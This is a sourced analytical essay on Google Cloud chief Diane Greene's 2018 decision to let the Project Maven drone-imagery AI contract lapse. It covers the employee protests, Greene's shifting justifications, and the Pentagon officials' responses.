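# Diane Greene's June 2018 announcement that Google would not renew its Project Maven contract

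## The Maven contract and how Greene defended it before June 2018

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told her staff that Google would let its contract for Project Maven lapse in March 2019 and would not seek a follow-on contract. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme, begun in April 2017, to identify objects in drone video using artificial intelligence. Greene had defended the contract for much of that spring, while thousands of Google employees asked the company to drop the work.

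Google Cloud is the division that sells computing power, storage and AI services to other organisations. In March 2016 Greene and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, appeared at a conference in San Francisco to persuade large businesses that Google was a serious rival to Amazon and Microsoft (Fortune, 2016). Two years later Amazon and Microsoft still dominated cloud sales to the US government, and Greene had made government contracts central to her strategy. Federal agencies are among the largest buyers of corporate computing and were only starting to move to the cloud (BNN Bloomberg, 2018). Nextgov's *Google Cloud Targets Federal Government* (2018) put federal spending on cloud and related services at more than $8.5 billion for the previous year.

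To compete for that money, a company needed approval under FedRAMP, the government's security standard for cloud services. Google received it on 14 March 2018. The largest contract in prospect was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Maven was tiny by comparison, but Google Cloud executives thought it would help them win bigger defence deals, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (BNN Bloomberg, 2018).

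### From drone video to an analyst's screen

The US military recorded more drone video than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case where five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

Maven's solution was object detection, software that finds and labels things in images. The software checks each frame of a drone's video and marks anything it recognises from its list of categories. A human analyst then judges whether the label is right and whether the object matters. The Pentagon first aimed to detect as many as 38 categories, including vehicles, according to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that revealed Google's role on 6 March 2018. Early versions were hard to use. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the programme, told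 Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the markers flickered and distracted the operators.

Google described its role modestly. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing TensorFlow APIs, which are interfaces to its free machine-learning library, for use on unclassified data. In April the company said it had supplied only open-source software available to any Google Cloud customer. These descriptions understated the work. According to an internal timeline, published in part in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a Google Cloud team travelled to Beale Air Force Base on 27 October 2017 to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the product. About 50 people were working on the project by then.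 Google engineers kept adjusting the product with the military, including its user interface, and were considering harder uses that the customer had raised, beyond “detection, classification, and (limited) tracking”.

Manson told Hendrix that Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran Maven day to day, wanted Google to produce both the detection algorithms and a "Google Earth for war", a digital map showing what the AI had found and where. How much of that map Google had agreed to build is less clear, but the Pentagon would not have needed 50 of Google's staff if it had only wanted free software.

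Maven's early results were poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from Manson's book that the programme sent its first algorithms to special operators in Somalia by the end of 2017, and that the operators found them useless and disconnected them. A Maven contractor later helped them find some use for the detections of people and vehicles, although more than half of the detections were wrong. In 2018 Maven spread to over 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. These results are not a fair measure of Google's software, because Maven had several suppliers. Google's timeline had the Air Force analysts starting as its primary testers only in June 2018, so the algorithms in Somalia were unlikely to be Google's.

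The software did not order strikes, but critics worried about how its labels would be used. To strike a vehicle from a drone, someone has to find it, recognise it and know where it is, and object detection speeds up the first two steps. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, wrote that the programme could improve the targeting of drone strikes. The Intercept went further and described the task set for bidders as helping analysts to better target bombing raids on the Islamic State. General Steve Wilson, vice chief of staff of the Air Force, rejected the connection in April 2018, saying that Maven automated repetitive work and did not use machines “in a targeting function”. Manson's later reporting supports the critics' view. She told Bateman that Cukor's idea was a white dot on the map that a user could click to get the coordinates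 and use them for targeting.

### What the contract was worth

Google signed the 18-month Maven contract in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia. *Google is quietly providing AI technology for drone strike targeting project* (Fang, 2018) pointed out that this arrangement kept Google's part out of public view. Google wanted its role kept quiet. Aileen Black, a member of its defence sales team, told colleagues in a September 2017 email that the terms barred press releases without mutual consent and that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without Google's approval. Black also warned that the news would get out eventually and suggested that Google release it first. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, feared that the press would accuse the company of secretly building AI weapons, and urged colleagues to protect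 the "Humanistic AI" image that she and Greene had been discussing. Google announced nothing, and most of its employees learned of Maven in early 2018 from a colleague's unsanctioned post on an internal network.

When staff objected, Greene told a company town hall that the contract was “only” for $9 million, The New York Times reported. According to Black's email, the whole deal was worth $25–30 million, of which $15 million would go to Google over 18 months. No published account explains the difference between the $9 million and $15 million figures.

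The larger discrepancy concerns later work. “As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year,” Black wrote. The Intercept took this as Google's expected annual revenue. BNN Bloomberg, drawing on emails that The New York Times had reported, wrote that executives expected the deal to top $250 million in total. Black's wording doesn't quite fit either version, because “budgeted” “spend” sounds like the Pentagon's outlay on the programme, which Google would have shared with ECS Federal and other suppliers. If Google had kept the half to three-fifths that Black gave it in the first deal, it would have earned roughly $125–150 million a year. That figure is only an illustration, since nobody knew how the Pentagon would divide later work, but on any of these readings the sales team expected Maven to become many times larger than the contract Greene described.

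Greene may have quoted the current contract accurately and still misled her audience about why Google wanted it. Black called the programme "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud, apparently meaning JEDI, and reported that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, a benefit she called "priceless". A senior defence official also linked Maven to the Pentagon's cloud plans in Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon's Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018), calling the project a "pathfinder" for future collaboration. The Intercept did not name Greene among the participants in the email chain, so the chain is evidence of what her sales staff expected but only indirect evidence of what she knew.

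### Greene's case to her staff

Google first defended the contract publicly in March 2018, when a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the technology “flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only.” Greene used the same term, “non-offensive”, in an interview with Bloomberg News that month. Several people at Google, including AI engineers, told Bloomberg that they did not accept the description. Employees made the rest of Greene's defence public by quoting her in their letter or describing her meetings anonymously.

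Greene was more specific inside the company, where she assured employees that the technology would not “operate or fly drones” or “be used to launch weapons”. The quotations come from her critics' letter to Pichai, an employee petition that TechSparx (2018) reprinted in full. The signers granted that her assurances ruled out a narrow set of direct uses, but replied that Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it to help with those same tasks once it had it. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire, and that the company could not “outsource the moral responsibility” for its technologies to third parties.

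The letter ended by demanding that Google “cancel this project immediately” and that it write, publish and enforce a clear policy under which “neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology”. Greene could not have met the second demand by letting the Maven contract expire, because it covered all warfare technology.

More than 3,100 employees had signed the letter when The New York Times reported on it on 4 April. The count passed 4,000 by 1 June, roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff, and eventually came close to 5,000, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019). Opinions within the company varied. Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, supported selling the defence industry services such as Gmail but had reservations about AI in autonomous weapons. Maven fell somewhere between the two.

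Management tried to answer the objections in person. At a weekly all-hands meeting in March, an employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, replied that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Kowitt judged that this would have been enough at some companies but was not at Google.

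Greene gave her fullest defence on Wednesday 11 April. The New York Times described a three-session debate that day between Greene and Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher who opposed the contract. Vint Cerf, a Google executive and one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, also took part. Defense One described a town hall on Maven that Greene hosted on “Wednesday”, but did not mention Whittaker, Cerf or multiple sessions. These were very probably the same event. Meyer (2018), in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*, wrote on Friday 13 April that the town hall had taken place that week, which puts it on the 11th, and Kowitt later referred to three town halls on the ethics of AI, which matches the three sessions. However, no account confirms that they were one event, and Greene could have held a separate meeting that day.

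According to people with direct knowledge of the town hall, Greene called Maven a "proof of concept" without saying what it was meant to prove. She said that Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology, and she reportedly expressed regret that it had signed the Maven contract before it had them. Meyer describes her as "sorry", but neither article quotes her own words on this point. She promised that Google would not commit to any further work on Maven or anything similar until the principles were in place. This left Google free to renew the contract if the principles allowed it.

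In the debate, Greene maintained that Maven did not put AI to offensive use, and Whittaker answered that no clear line separates offensive from non-offensive uses of such technology. They were partly talking about different things. Greene was right if “non-offensive” describes only what the software did, which was to label images for a person to check. But Google could not promise that the military would use the labels non-offensively, because the analysts and their commanders would decide that. Kraus recounts a live American raid, early in Maven's use, in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The same detection could save soldiers from an ambush or give them a person to shoot.

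Whittaker had the stronger argument about Maven's use, although its high error rate suggests that it contributed little to any strike in early 2018. Greene repeated at the town hall that Google would not build weapons for the Pentagon, but she never defined "weapons", which did not help her case. Several employees told Defense One afterwards that they were surprised Google might pursue JEDI at all, and that many colleagues would object to cloud services that supported combat even indirectly.

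Some employees resigned despite the promise of principles. Gray (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that by mid-May about a dozen were resigning over Maven, for reasons ranging from ethical concerns to a lack of transparency. One of them, unnamed, had grown “less and less impressed” with how the company treated people's concerns. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, also quit over the project and told Kowitt that it had felt like “such a betrayal”.

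Outside academics supported the employees in May with a letter to Greene, Pichai and Larry Page, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018), a post by one of the first signatories, the invitation to sign came from Lilly Irani of the University of California, San Diego. Peter Asaro of The New School organised the letter. More than 700 academics had signed by 1 June. They wanted Google to end the contract, and Google and Alphabet to commit to developing no military technologies and to keeping the personal data they collect out of military use. The employees had not made that last demand, which came from the academics' fear of an alliance between companies that hold data on people across the globe and “one country’s military”.

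On Thursday 31 May, The Intercept published the sales team's emails. Google had told The New York Times that week that the principles it was drafting would rule out the use of AI in weaponry. Jane Hynes, a Google Cloud spokesperson, stood by that statement and declined to discuss the emails.

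## What Greene said on 1 June and in public afterwards

Greene announced the decision on the morning of Friday 1 June 2018 at "Weather Report", the weekly meeting where Google Cloud staff heard how the business was doing. Google did not publish a transcript. Accounts of the meeting come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and they contain only a few phrases quoted directly. Greene wrote about the decision herself six days later, in a signed post on Google's blog.

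### The “Weather Report” meeting

Kate Conger of Gizmodo broke the news that day. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* reproduced the opening of her article. Conger's three sources had all attended the meeting, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). They told her that the contract would expire in 2019 and that Google would not seek another. They also gave her Greene's reasons, which do not appear in that day's reports from BuzzFeed, Bloomberg, The New York Times or The Intercept.

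Alba's *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*, in BuzzFeed News, had the fullest quotation, from a single source. Greene reportedly told staff, “We've always said this was an 18-month contract that we did”. She reportedly added that it would therefore end in March 2019 and that “there will be no follow-on to Maven.” Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) had the same sentences word for word, attributed to an unspecified number of “people familiar with the meeting”. The two reports may not be independent, since one person could have given both outlets the same notes or recording, or Bloomberg could have taken the quotation from BuzzFeed. This uncertainty matters little because Greene confirmed the substance in writing the following week.

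The New York Times also had one source, a person without permission to speak publicly. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) paraphrases Greene and does not quote her. It reports that she told staff Google was “backing away from the AI work with the military”. The Bend Bulletin also ran the article, as *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018). The Intercept cited “multiple people”, again without a number. Some of these sources may have spoken to several outlets, so the five reports could rest on as few as three witnesses. Google declined to comment to The Intercept. A spokesperson did not immediately answer Conger's questions about Greene's remarks, according to the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

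The Associated Press (2018), summarising the Gizmodo, BuzzFeed and New York Times reports, wrote that the contract ran to the end of 2019, an error that circulated widely. The 18-month contract began in September 2017 and ended in March 2019, the month Greene named. The Associated Press probably misread "expires in 2019". Its date would have kept Google working on Maven for nineteen months after the announcement instead of about nine.

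Letting the work lapse was a change of plan, though Greene's phrase "we've always said" made it sound like what Google had intended all along. She was right about the contract's length, but the emails that The Intercept had published the day before showed that her sales team expected Maven to grow many times over.

### Cost and timing

According to Conger's sources, Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had decided to take the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Both statements are Conger's paraphrases, including the word "terrible", which Engadget softened to "bad".

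In November, a New York Times article carried by WRAL TechWire worded the first reason a little differently, reporting that Greene had said Google would not have sought the contract if its officials had anticipated the criticism from employees. In both versions, her argument was about the harm the contract had done to Google. That argument would have given the company no reason to stop if nobody had protested, unlike a moral objection to helping the military search drone footage, which would have applied even if the work had stayed secret.

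Greene does not specify the harm to Google in any of the reports. The most obvious harm was the resignations and the anger of AI researchers, whom Google could not easily replace. Wakabayashi and Shane also wrote that business-minded officials at Google worried the protests would damage its chances of winning more work from the Defense Department. Even an executive who wanted more Pentagon business could therefore have had reason to give up a small contract to calm the staff.

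The second reason explains how Google came to sign the contract, but is little help in judging whether it should have. It also implies that Google had since become less eager for military work. That is hard to reconcile with BNN Bloomberg's report that Greene's division, Google Cloud, was still in the running for JEDI and for a second Pentagon deal, the Defense Enterprise Office Solutions contract, worth $8 billion over ten years for email and document software. A Google spokeswoman would not confirm whether the company was bidding for either. Greene may have meant that Google had become choosier about military AI in particular, but that isn't in Conger's paraphrase.

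The closest thing to an ethical statement from the meeting is a remark that Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military* took from Gizmodo. Greene reportedly described Google as at the forefront of the discussion about responsible AI and said that “it is incumbent on [Google] to show leadership”. The remark concerned the company's future role and left open whether Maven had been irresponsible. In April she had reportedly regretted that Google signed the contract before it had ethical principles, but this regret was about the order of events and left the same question open.

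Her audience may partly explain this. She was speaking at a business update to the people who sold and ran Google's cloud services, some of whom would have to keep working on Maven until March. Telling them that the work was wrong would have been awkward, even if she believed it. The reports show that she made a business case for stopping, but she may also have had other reasons.

### Which contracts were “similar”?

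On Friday afternoon, employees who had signed the petition received an email, which BNN Bloomberg's reporters saw. According to the email, Greene had also promised that Google “will not pursue similar DoD contracts”. The Intercept's sources seemed to contradict this, saying that the company had not committed to forgo other military AI contracts.

Both accounts could be accurate. Greene could have ruled out contracts like Maven while leaving Google free to sell the Pentagon other kinds of AI. How much she ruled out depends on what counts as “similar”, which could mean only the analysis of drone footage or any AI for the military. The broader meaning would have excluded much more than drone work, because Greene's staff pitched machine learning as part of ordinary cloud services, including Gmail. People with knowledge of the meeting told BNN Bloomberg that she did not discuss JEDI, the largest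 contract in prospect, or other cloud deals.

The email is weaker evidence than it first appears because the employees who wrote it chose the quoted words, and they were celebrating and had reason to take Greene's remarks generously. Greene may also have been repeating her April promise, which Fortune (2018) worded as no further work on Maven "or similar projects" without ethical principles in place, and the employees may have left out the condition. The New York Times paraphrase is ambiguous, since "the AI work with the military" could mean Maven or military AI in general. Wakabayashi and Shane wrote that it was unclear whether Google was reacting to bad publicity or giving up military work more broadly.

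Google's later statements fit the narrow reading better. Greene's post of 7 June ruled out follow-on contracts for Maven but did not mention similar ones. If she did make the wider promise on 1 June, she did not put it in writing. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, said the decision was about “a discrete contract, not a broader statement” on working with the Pentagon (Defense One, *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*, 2019).

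### The post of 7 June

The best evidence of Greene's position is a text she signed, *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018), which she wrote for customers and partners on the day Google published its AI Principles. She told them that Google would not support the use of AI for “weaponized systems” and hoped that they could “understand and respect this decision”. Employees had spent months asking Google to do less for the military, but Greene was reassuring buyers, some of them in government, that Google would still do a lot for it.

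She described Maven as a "limited contract" involving drone video and "low-res object identification using AI", and said that "saving lives was the overarching intent." She did not say whose intent or whose lives she meant. In the spring she had instead defended the work as "non-offensive", which critics could test against what the military did with the labels. A claim about intent is much harder to refute, but it is also a less complete answer to critics, since Google's good intentions would not bind the military.

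Greene then wrote that Google had seen the need for a set of principles “at the start of considering the contract”. This would put the idea before September 2017, well before any protest. Dave (2018), in the Reuters report *Google Cloud names Thomas Kurian to replace CEO Diane Greene*, wrote instead that the backlash prompted a committee of top employees to issue the principles. The two accounts are compatible if Google recognised the need in 2017 and acted on it only once its staff objected. Fei-Fei Li's leaked email about “Humanistic AI” gives Greene's version slight support. But her version also reflects poorly on Google, because if the company knew at the start that it needed rules for such work, it signed the contract without them and published them about nine months later.

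Greene expected the results of using Google's products to be “overwhelmingly positive for the world” but conceded that “we can not control all downstream uses of our technology.” Meredith Whittaker and the letter's signers had argued something close to this as a reason to refuse the work. Greene was speaking about cloud computing and AI in general, and drew no conclusion about Maven. A seller of general-purpose computing could hardly treat every uncontrolled use as a reason not to sell, but Maven's use was much more foreseeable than most because Google knew who the customer was and what footage the software would process.

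Greene was firmest in ruling out cancellation of the existing contract. “I would like to be unequivocal that Google Cloud honors its contracts,” she wrote. There would be no follow-on contracts for Maven, and Google was therefore working with its customer to meet its obligations “in a way that works long-term for them” and fits the AI Principles. The reference to the long term suggests a handover that would leave the Pentagon with something it could keep using after March 2019. Dropping a customer halfway through a contract would have looked bad for a company trying to persuade large organisations to depend on its servers. But a careful handover would have been less reassuring to employees who objected to Maven, since it would help the programme continue without Google.

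Greene gave no reason in the post for not renewing the contract. She wrote that Google could finish the existing work consistently with its new principles, so it is not obvious why those principles would have excluded more of the same work after March. Google may have feared that a follow-on contract would move closer to targeting, but Greene did not say so. She also did not repeat what she had reportedly told her staff about the backlash and the earlier appetite for military work. She acknowledged only "public focus" on the contract and "calls for Google to cancel" it. The two reasons that Conger's sources reported are therefore the only direct explanation of the non-renewal attributed to Greene in June 2018.

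Greene said Google would not pursue "certain types of government contracts" but would continue to work with government organisations on cybersecurity, productivity tools, healthcare and other cloud projects. She named the military and veterans among those it would support.

This was a partial concession to the employee letter. The signers had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately and to adopt a policy against all “warfare technology”. Greene refused immediate cancellation but ruled out the renewal that would have kept Google on Maven after March 2019. Google then adopted a much narrower policy, which covered AI and ruled out weapons. A system that plans troop movements or keeps a military network running is warfare technology on most readings of the phrase, but it isn't obviously a weapon. The employees could fairly claim to have ended Google's part in Maven, but they had not taken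 the company out of what they called the business of war.

### Greene's later remarks and departure

Greene returned to the subject later in June, at a Fortune dinner in San Francisco. She said technology was moving faster than regulators could and that educating them was a large part of her job. According to Fortune's *Google’s Diane Greene Says Tech Companies Need to Set Boundaries*, she compared technology companies to governments writing constitutions, which have to settle how they will operate and what they value. She said a company has to discuss “the worst possible use” of its technology and then decide whether that use is acceptable.

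This standard is stricter than the one in her post, where she defended Maven by its overarching intent. The petition's signers had been worrying about the obvious worst use of software that finds people and vehicles in drone video, but neither report of the dinner has Greene applying the standard to Maven. The standard also only requires a company to consider the worst use and take a position on it, so Google could have done that and still gone ahead with Maven. Sandoval reported in *Google Cloud CEO explains why your business needs AI* that when someone asked Greene whether every company should have such guidelines, she answered, without saying yes or no, that the question was on everybody's mind and that AI was “a real frontier”.

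On 16 November 2018 Greene announced that she would leave Google Cloud in January. In a company blog post quoted in *Google Cloud CEO Diane Greene Is Stepping Down* (Vanian, 2018), she wrote that she had planned to stay two years, had stayed three, and now wanted to turn to mentoring and education, including investing in female founders with engineering or science backgrounds. She kept her seat on Alphabet's board. None of the passages that Vanian, Reuters or The New York Times quoted from the post concerns Maven.

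Reporters themselves linked Greene's departure to Maven. The New York Times article in WRAL TechWire introduced her as the executive whose pursuit of Pentagon AI contracts had set off a worker uprising. Dave wrote that she was leaving after a "tumultuous year" and judged that the AI Principles had limited the cloud unit's potential customers. Maven may have made the job less attractive to her or made Google less inclined to keep her, but neither article offers evidence that she lost the post because of it. Google Cloud was also still well behind Amazon and Microsoft, a common reason to replace a chief executive.

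Greene gave a longer account of her time at Google to Lyons (2022), in *Diane Greene, Part 2*. She said she had helped develop the AI Principles because she and Google cared how people used AI, and because the company had no agreed way of deciding “what was okay and what wasn't okay.” She did not name Maven or mention the protests. She regretted not having spent more time “educating everyone internally”, and gave as examples the legal and finance staff, who would have understood her division better when it wanted to buy companies. Without those examples, the remark could be mistaken for a comment on the revolt.

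A more surprising but poorly sourced version dates from 2025. An automatically compiled profile, published alongside *The House Fund Presents x Diane Greene* (2025), quotes her as saying that Google “signed the contract to provide AI for mine detection and disaster response” and that the Defense Department told her the headlines “really bore the hallmarks of foreign interference from state actors.” The profile does not give the occasion for these remarks. It draws elsewhere on an April 2025 keynote, so the most likely occasion is her speech to the MIT Club of Northern California on 24 April, *MITCNC Spotlight 2025 Keynote by Diane Greene, Founder/CEO of VMWare* (2025).

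If the quotations are accurate, mine detection would be one example of the “saving lives” she mentioned in her 2018 post. But in that post, written while the contract was running, she described drone footage and object identification and mentioned neither mines nor disasters. The suggestion of foreign interference has even less support. Conger's three sources had attended Greene's own staff meeting, and more than 4,000 Google employees had signed the petition, though foreign governments may have amplified the coverage.

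## How protesters and defence officials responded

The protesters saw Greene's announcement as a victory but thought there was more to do. The organisers began their email to the petition's signers that Friday afternoon with “Today was big” and wrote, “We demonstrated that employees have a voice.” BNN Bloomberg also quoted their warning about the AI Principles, which Google was due to publish the following week. Employees had “worked to make this happen”, the organisers wrote, and had to ensure “that we are not cut out of the process.” They were also concerned about the principles' “governance mechanisms”, presumably the people and procedures that would decide whether a contract broke the rules.

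The protesters had reason to worry about who was writing Google's guidelines for military contracts, because the effect of any ban on weapons would depend largely on how a weapon was defined. Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018) reports that nine people were drafting the guidelines, while thousands of employees had signed the petition.

Meredith Whittaker, who had debated Greene in April, wrote on Twitter that she was “incredibly happy”, and repeated the petition's line that Google should not be in the business of war. By then, more than 700 employees had joined an internal online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors to discuss ways of protesting. One of Reuters' sources said that some planned a public rally in San Francisco in July, during a Google conference. Greene's announcement may have prevented the rally, though there is no evidence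 that the plan influenced her.

Several Google employees told BNN Bloomberg on the day of the announcement that they opposed any further Pentagon contracts, because they thought these would support military work similar to Maven. Peter Asaro, who had organised the academics' letter, doubted that Google could sell the Pentagon cloud services and keep its AI out of the deal. He said many of those services were “tied to the AI that they’re using”.

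The Pentagon's plans supported Asaro's argument. Its statement of objectives for JEDI presented the cloud as a way for "warfighters" to make decisions at "mission-speed". At an October 2017 meeting at Google, Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, asked for "a built-in AI capability" in every future system that the department deployed in the field, according to notes seen by Reuters. If that happened, a company could hardly avoid military AI just by avoiding Maven. Google could still draw a line somewhere, because office email is very different from a drone feed, even if the cases in between were unclear.

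### What the Pentagon said and what officials felt

The Pentagon said almost nothing in public. On 1 June a spokeswoman, Major Audricia Harris, told Reuters that the department valued “all of our relationships” with the universities and companies involved in Maven. She told the Washington Post that it “would not be appropriate” to comment on dealings between a main contractor and its subcontractor (Harwell, 2018, *Google to drop Pentagon AI contract after employee objections*). Google was in fact a subcontractor. Harris gave VOA the same answer more than three weeks later.

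Five people familiar with internal discussions at the Department of Defense described frustration, distress and even anger there to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom. “We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative,” wrote the author of a memo sent to roughly 50 defence officials on 28 June. The author warned that the department could not compete with its adversaries without winning the “hearts and minds” of key supporters.

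Maven had cost only about $70 million in 2017, out of a Pentagon budget of about $600 billion, but officials were alarmed because the best AI engineers worked for commercial technology companies and the Pentagon could not order them to help. "Narrative" is an odd word for the problem, because the protesters had understood fairly well what Maven's software did. They objected to what the military might do with it, and better publicity would not have changed that objection.

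### Robert Work's case against Google

Robert Work made the fullest public argument against the decision on 26 June, at a conference in Washington. He had approved Maven as deputy defence secretary, but left office in July 2017. He had recently joined the board of advisers of Govini, a data company, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018).

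Work said he was “alarmed” and hoped that Google's exit was not a “canary in the coal mine” for the rest of the industry. He described Maven as a “pathfinder”, a trial to show military operators what AI could do. He said the Pentagon had deliberately picked “the absolute least objectionable thing” for it, which was teaching software to look for things on video. The Pentagon needed such software because a drone carrying a sensor called Gorgon Stare could film a whole city, but three seven-person teams working constantly could analyse only about 15 per cent of the footage. Tadjdeh's *Google Versus The Pentagon* quotes Work as saying that “the other 85 percent of the tape was on the floor.”

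He conceded that Maven “might end up with us taking a shot”, but argued that it could also “easily save lives”. In response to employees' fears that their work might contribute to a death, he said it might also save “500 Americans or 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians”, as quoted by MeriTalk. He concluded that the employees had created “an enormous moral hazard for themselves”.

In economics, moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear the losses, like a driver who gets careless once insured. Work seems to have used the term more loosely, to mean that by refusing to help, the employees became partly responsible for deaths their help could have prevented. The economic meaning fits in one respect, because any harm from Google's refusal would fall on soldiers and civilians, not on engineers in California.

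Work also accused the employees of inconsistency. Google had opened an AI centre in China, where the government's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian technology to flow to the armed forces. He said that anything done at the centre would end up with the Chinese military, and that he had not heard Google's employees object. Even if he was right about the centre, Google could have answered the charge of inconsistency by closing it, which would not have changed the merits of Maven.

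Work also complained that Google's employees "never talked to DOD, as I understand it", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*. MeriTalk took him to mean that Google had left without meeting the department to discuss its exit. Work had been out of office for almost a year by then, and "as I understand it" suggests that he was relying on what others had told him.

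Paul Scharre, another former Pentagon official, told VOA that he understood why Google might not want to build weapons, but he thought Maven was “clearly not a weapons technology” because it helped people understand a battlefield. For anyone worried only about civilian deaths, he said, that was “only good”.

Work's phrase "least objectionable" fairly describes Maven's first task, but is less fair to the programme's purpose. He later told Katrina Manson that he had always seen AI as a route to autonomy. As she explained to Hendrix, he imagined both a system that would find targets and pair them with weapons, and robots that would cross the front line first. Manson told The Wire China that officials avoided the word "targeting" for several years, even in internal discussions, although some of the founders had targeting in mind from the start. An engineer who refused to work on the first task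 because of what it would lead to was judging the programme much as its founders did.

### Counting lives saved

Work offered the figure of 500 lives as an illustration, not an estimate, and two speakers on a later panel at the same conference doubted that anyone could produce a useful estimate. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, said that counting lives saved obscures the "second, third, and fourth-order effects" of a technology. She pointed out that Google was a multinational and that helping the American defence industry might also help other countries. In VOA's account, she said that such work could hurt Google's business abroad. Christina Monaco, a serving official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the government, questioned how anyone could count the lives saved by an action not taken.

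Monaco's difficulty applies to both sides, since the protesters could not show how many people Maven would kill, nor the Pentagon how many it would save. Roff's objection weakens Work's argument more, because it concerns effects that his example left out. Software that makes strikes more accurate may also make them easier to order. If commanders then order many more of them, civilian deaths could rise even though each strike is less likely to hit the wrong person.

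A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained more bluntly to Manson, “People always say it will save lives. And they don’t really specify how.” Kraus thinks the engineer was wrong, taken literally, because software can spot civilians whom people would miss, but agrees that automation's overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear. That seems right, since the military has not published a comparison of similar strikes with and without Maven.

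Years after Google left, the US military used Maven's algorithms to help identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes caused one civilian casualty. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His case shows that strikes can still harm civilians when Maven helps identify the targets, but it does not show whether these strikes would have harmed more people without Maven.

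According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten civilians in an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The dead included Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The operators had no assistance from Maven, and the team member wrote on LinkedIn that the ten “would have been alive” if the effort to put AI on drone feeds “had not been delayed”.

For this untested counterfactual to hold, Google's exit would have to have delayed the programme enough to matter, although the company worked on Maven until 2019 and another firm then maintained its algorithms until early 2020. The software would also have to have been running on that drone's feed and to have changed the decision to fire. This last condition is the hardest to believe. The Intercept (2021) described how journalists on the ground quickly contradicted the government's account of who had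 died. Software that correctly labels a man and a car does not identify the man as a charity worker. It might have revealed someone the operators had missed, which could have stopped the strike, but nobody has shown that it would have.

### Could the Pentagon replace Google?

Work's argument also depends on Google being hard to replace, because if another company could do the job as well, Google's refusal would lead to few or no deaths. Current and former officials told the Center for Public Integrity that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over after Greene's announcement.

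Chris Lynch ran the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon unit that recruits technologists for a few years at a time. He said the military would use AI whatever Google decided, but without the industry's best people it would pay “somebody who is far less capable” to build a worse product, whose mistakes could put soldiers in danger. His argument is better than Work's because he explained how a refusal could lead to deaths even if the work continued. But he assumed that the replacement would be much worse, and gave no evidence about the firms that had volunteered.

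The same offers were awkward for the protesters, who could keep Google out of Maven but had little chance of stopping the project when so many other firms were willing to do the work. Keeping Google out could satisfy employees who simply did not want to take part, but not those who wanted to prevent drone strikes.

### Serving commanders

On 28 June, two days after Work spoke, General James Holmes, the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, became one of the first serving generals or admirals to defend Maven publicly after Google's decision. Holmes worried that other companies would follow Google, but he was gentler than Work. According to Defense One's *Project Maven Is Just the Beginning of the Military’s Use of AI* (2018), he called the dispute “part of being an American” and said that people rightly expected military tools to meet high standards. At the conference on 26 June, Captain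 Sean Heritage, who helped lead the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, had also played down the revolt, saying that many people in the industry were willing to work with the military.

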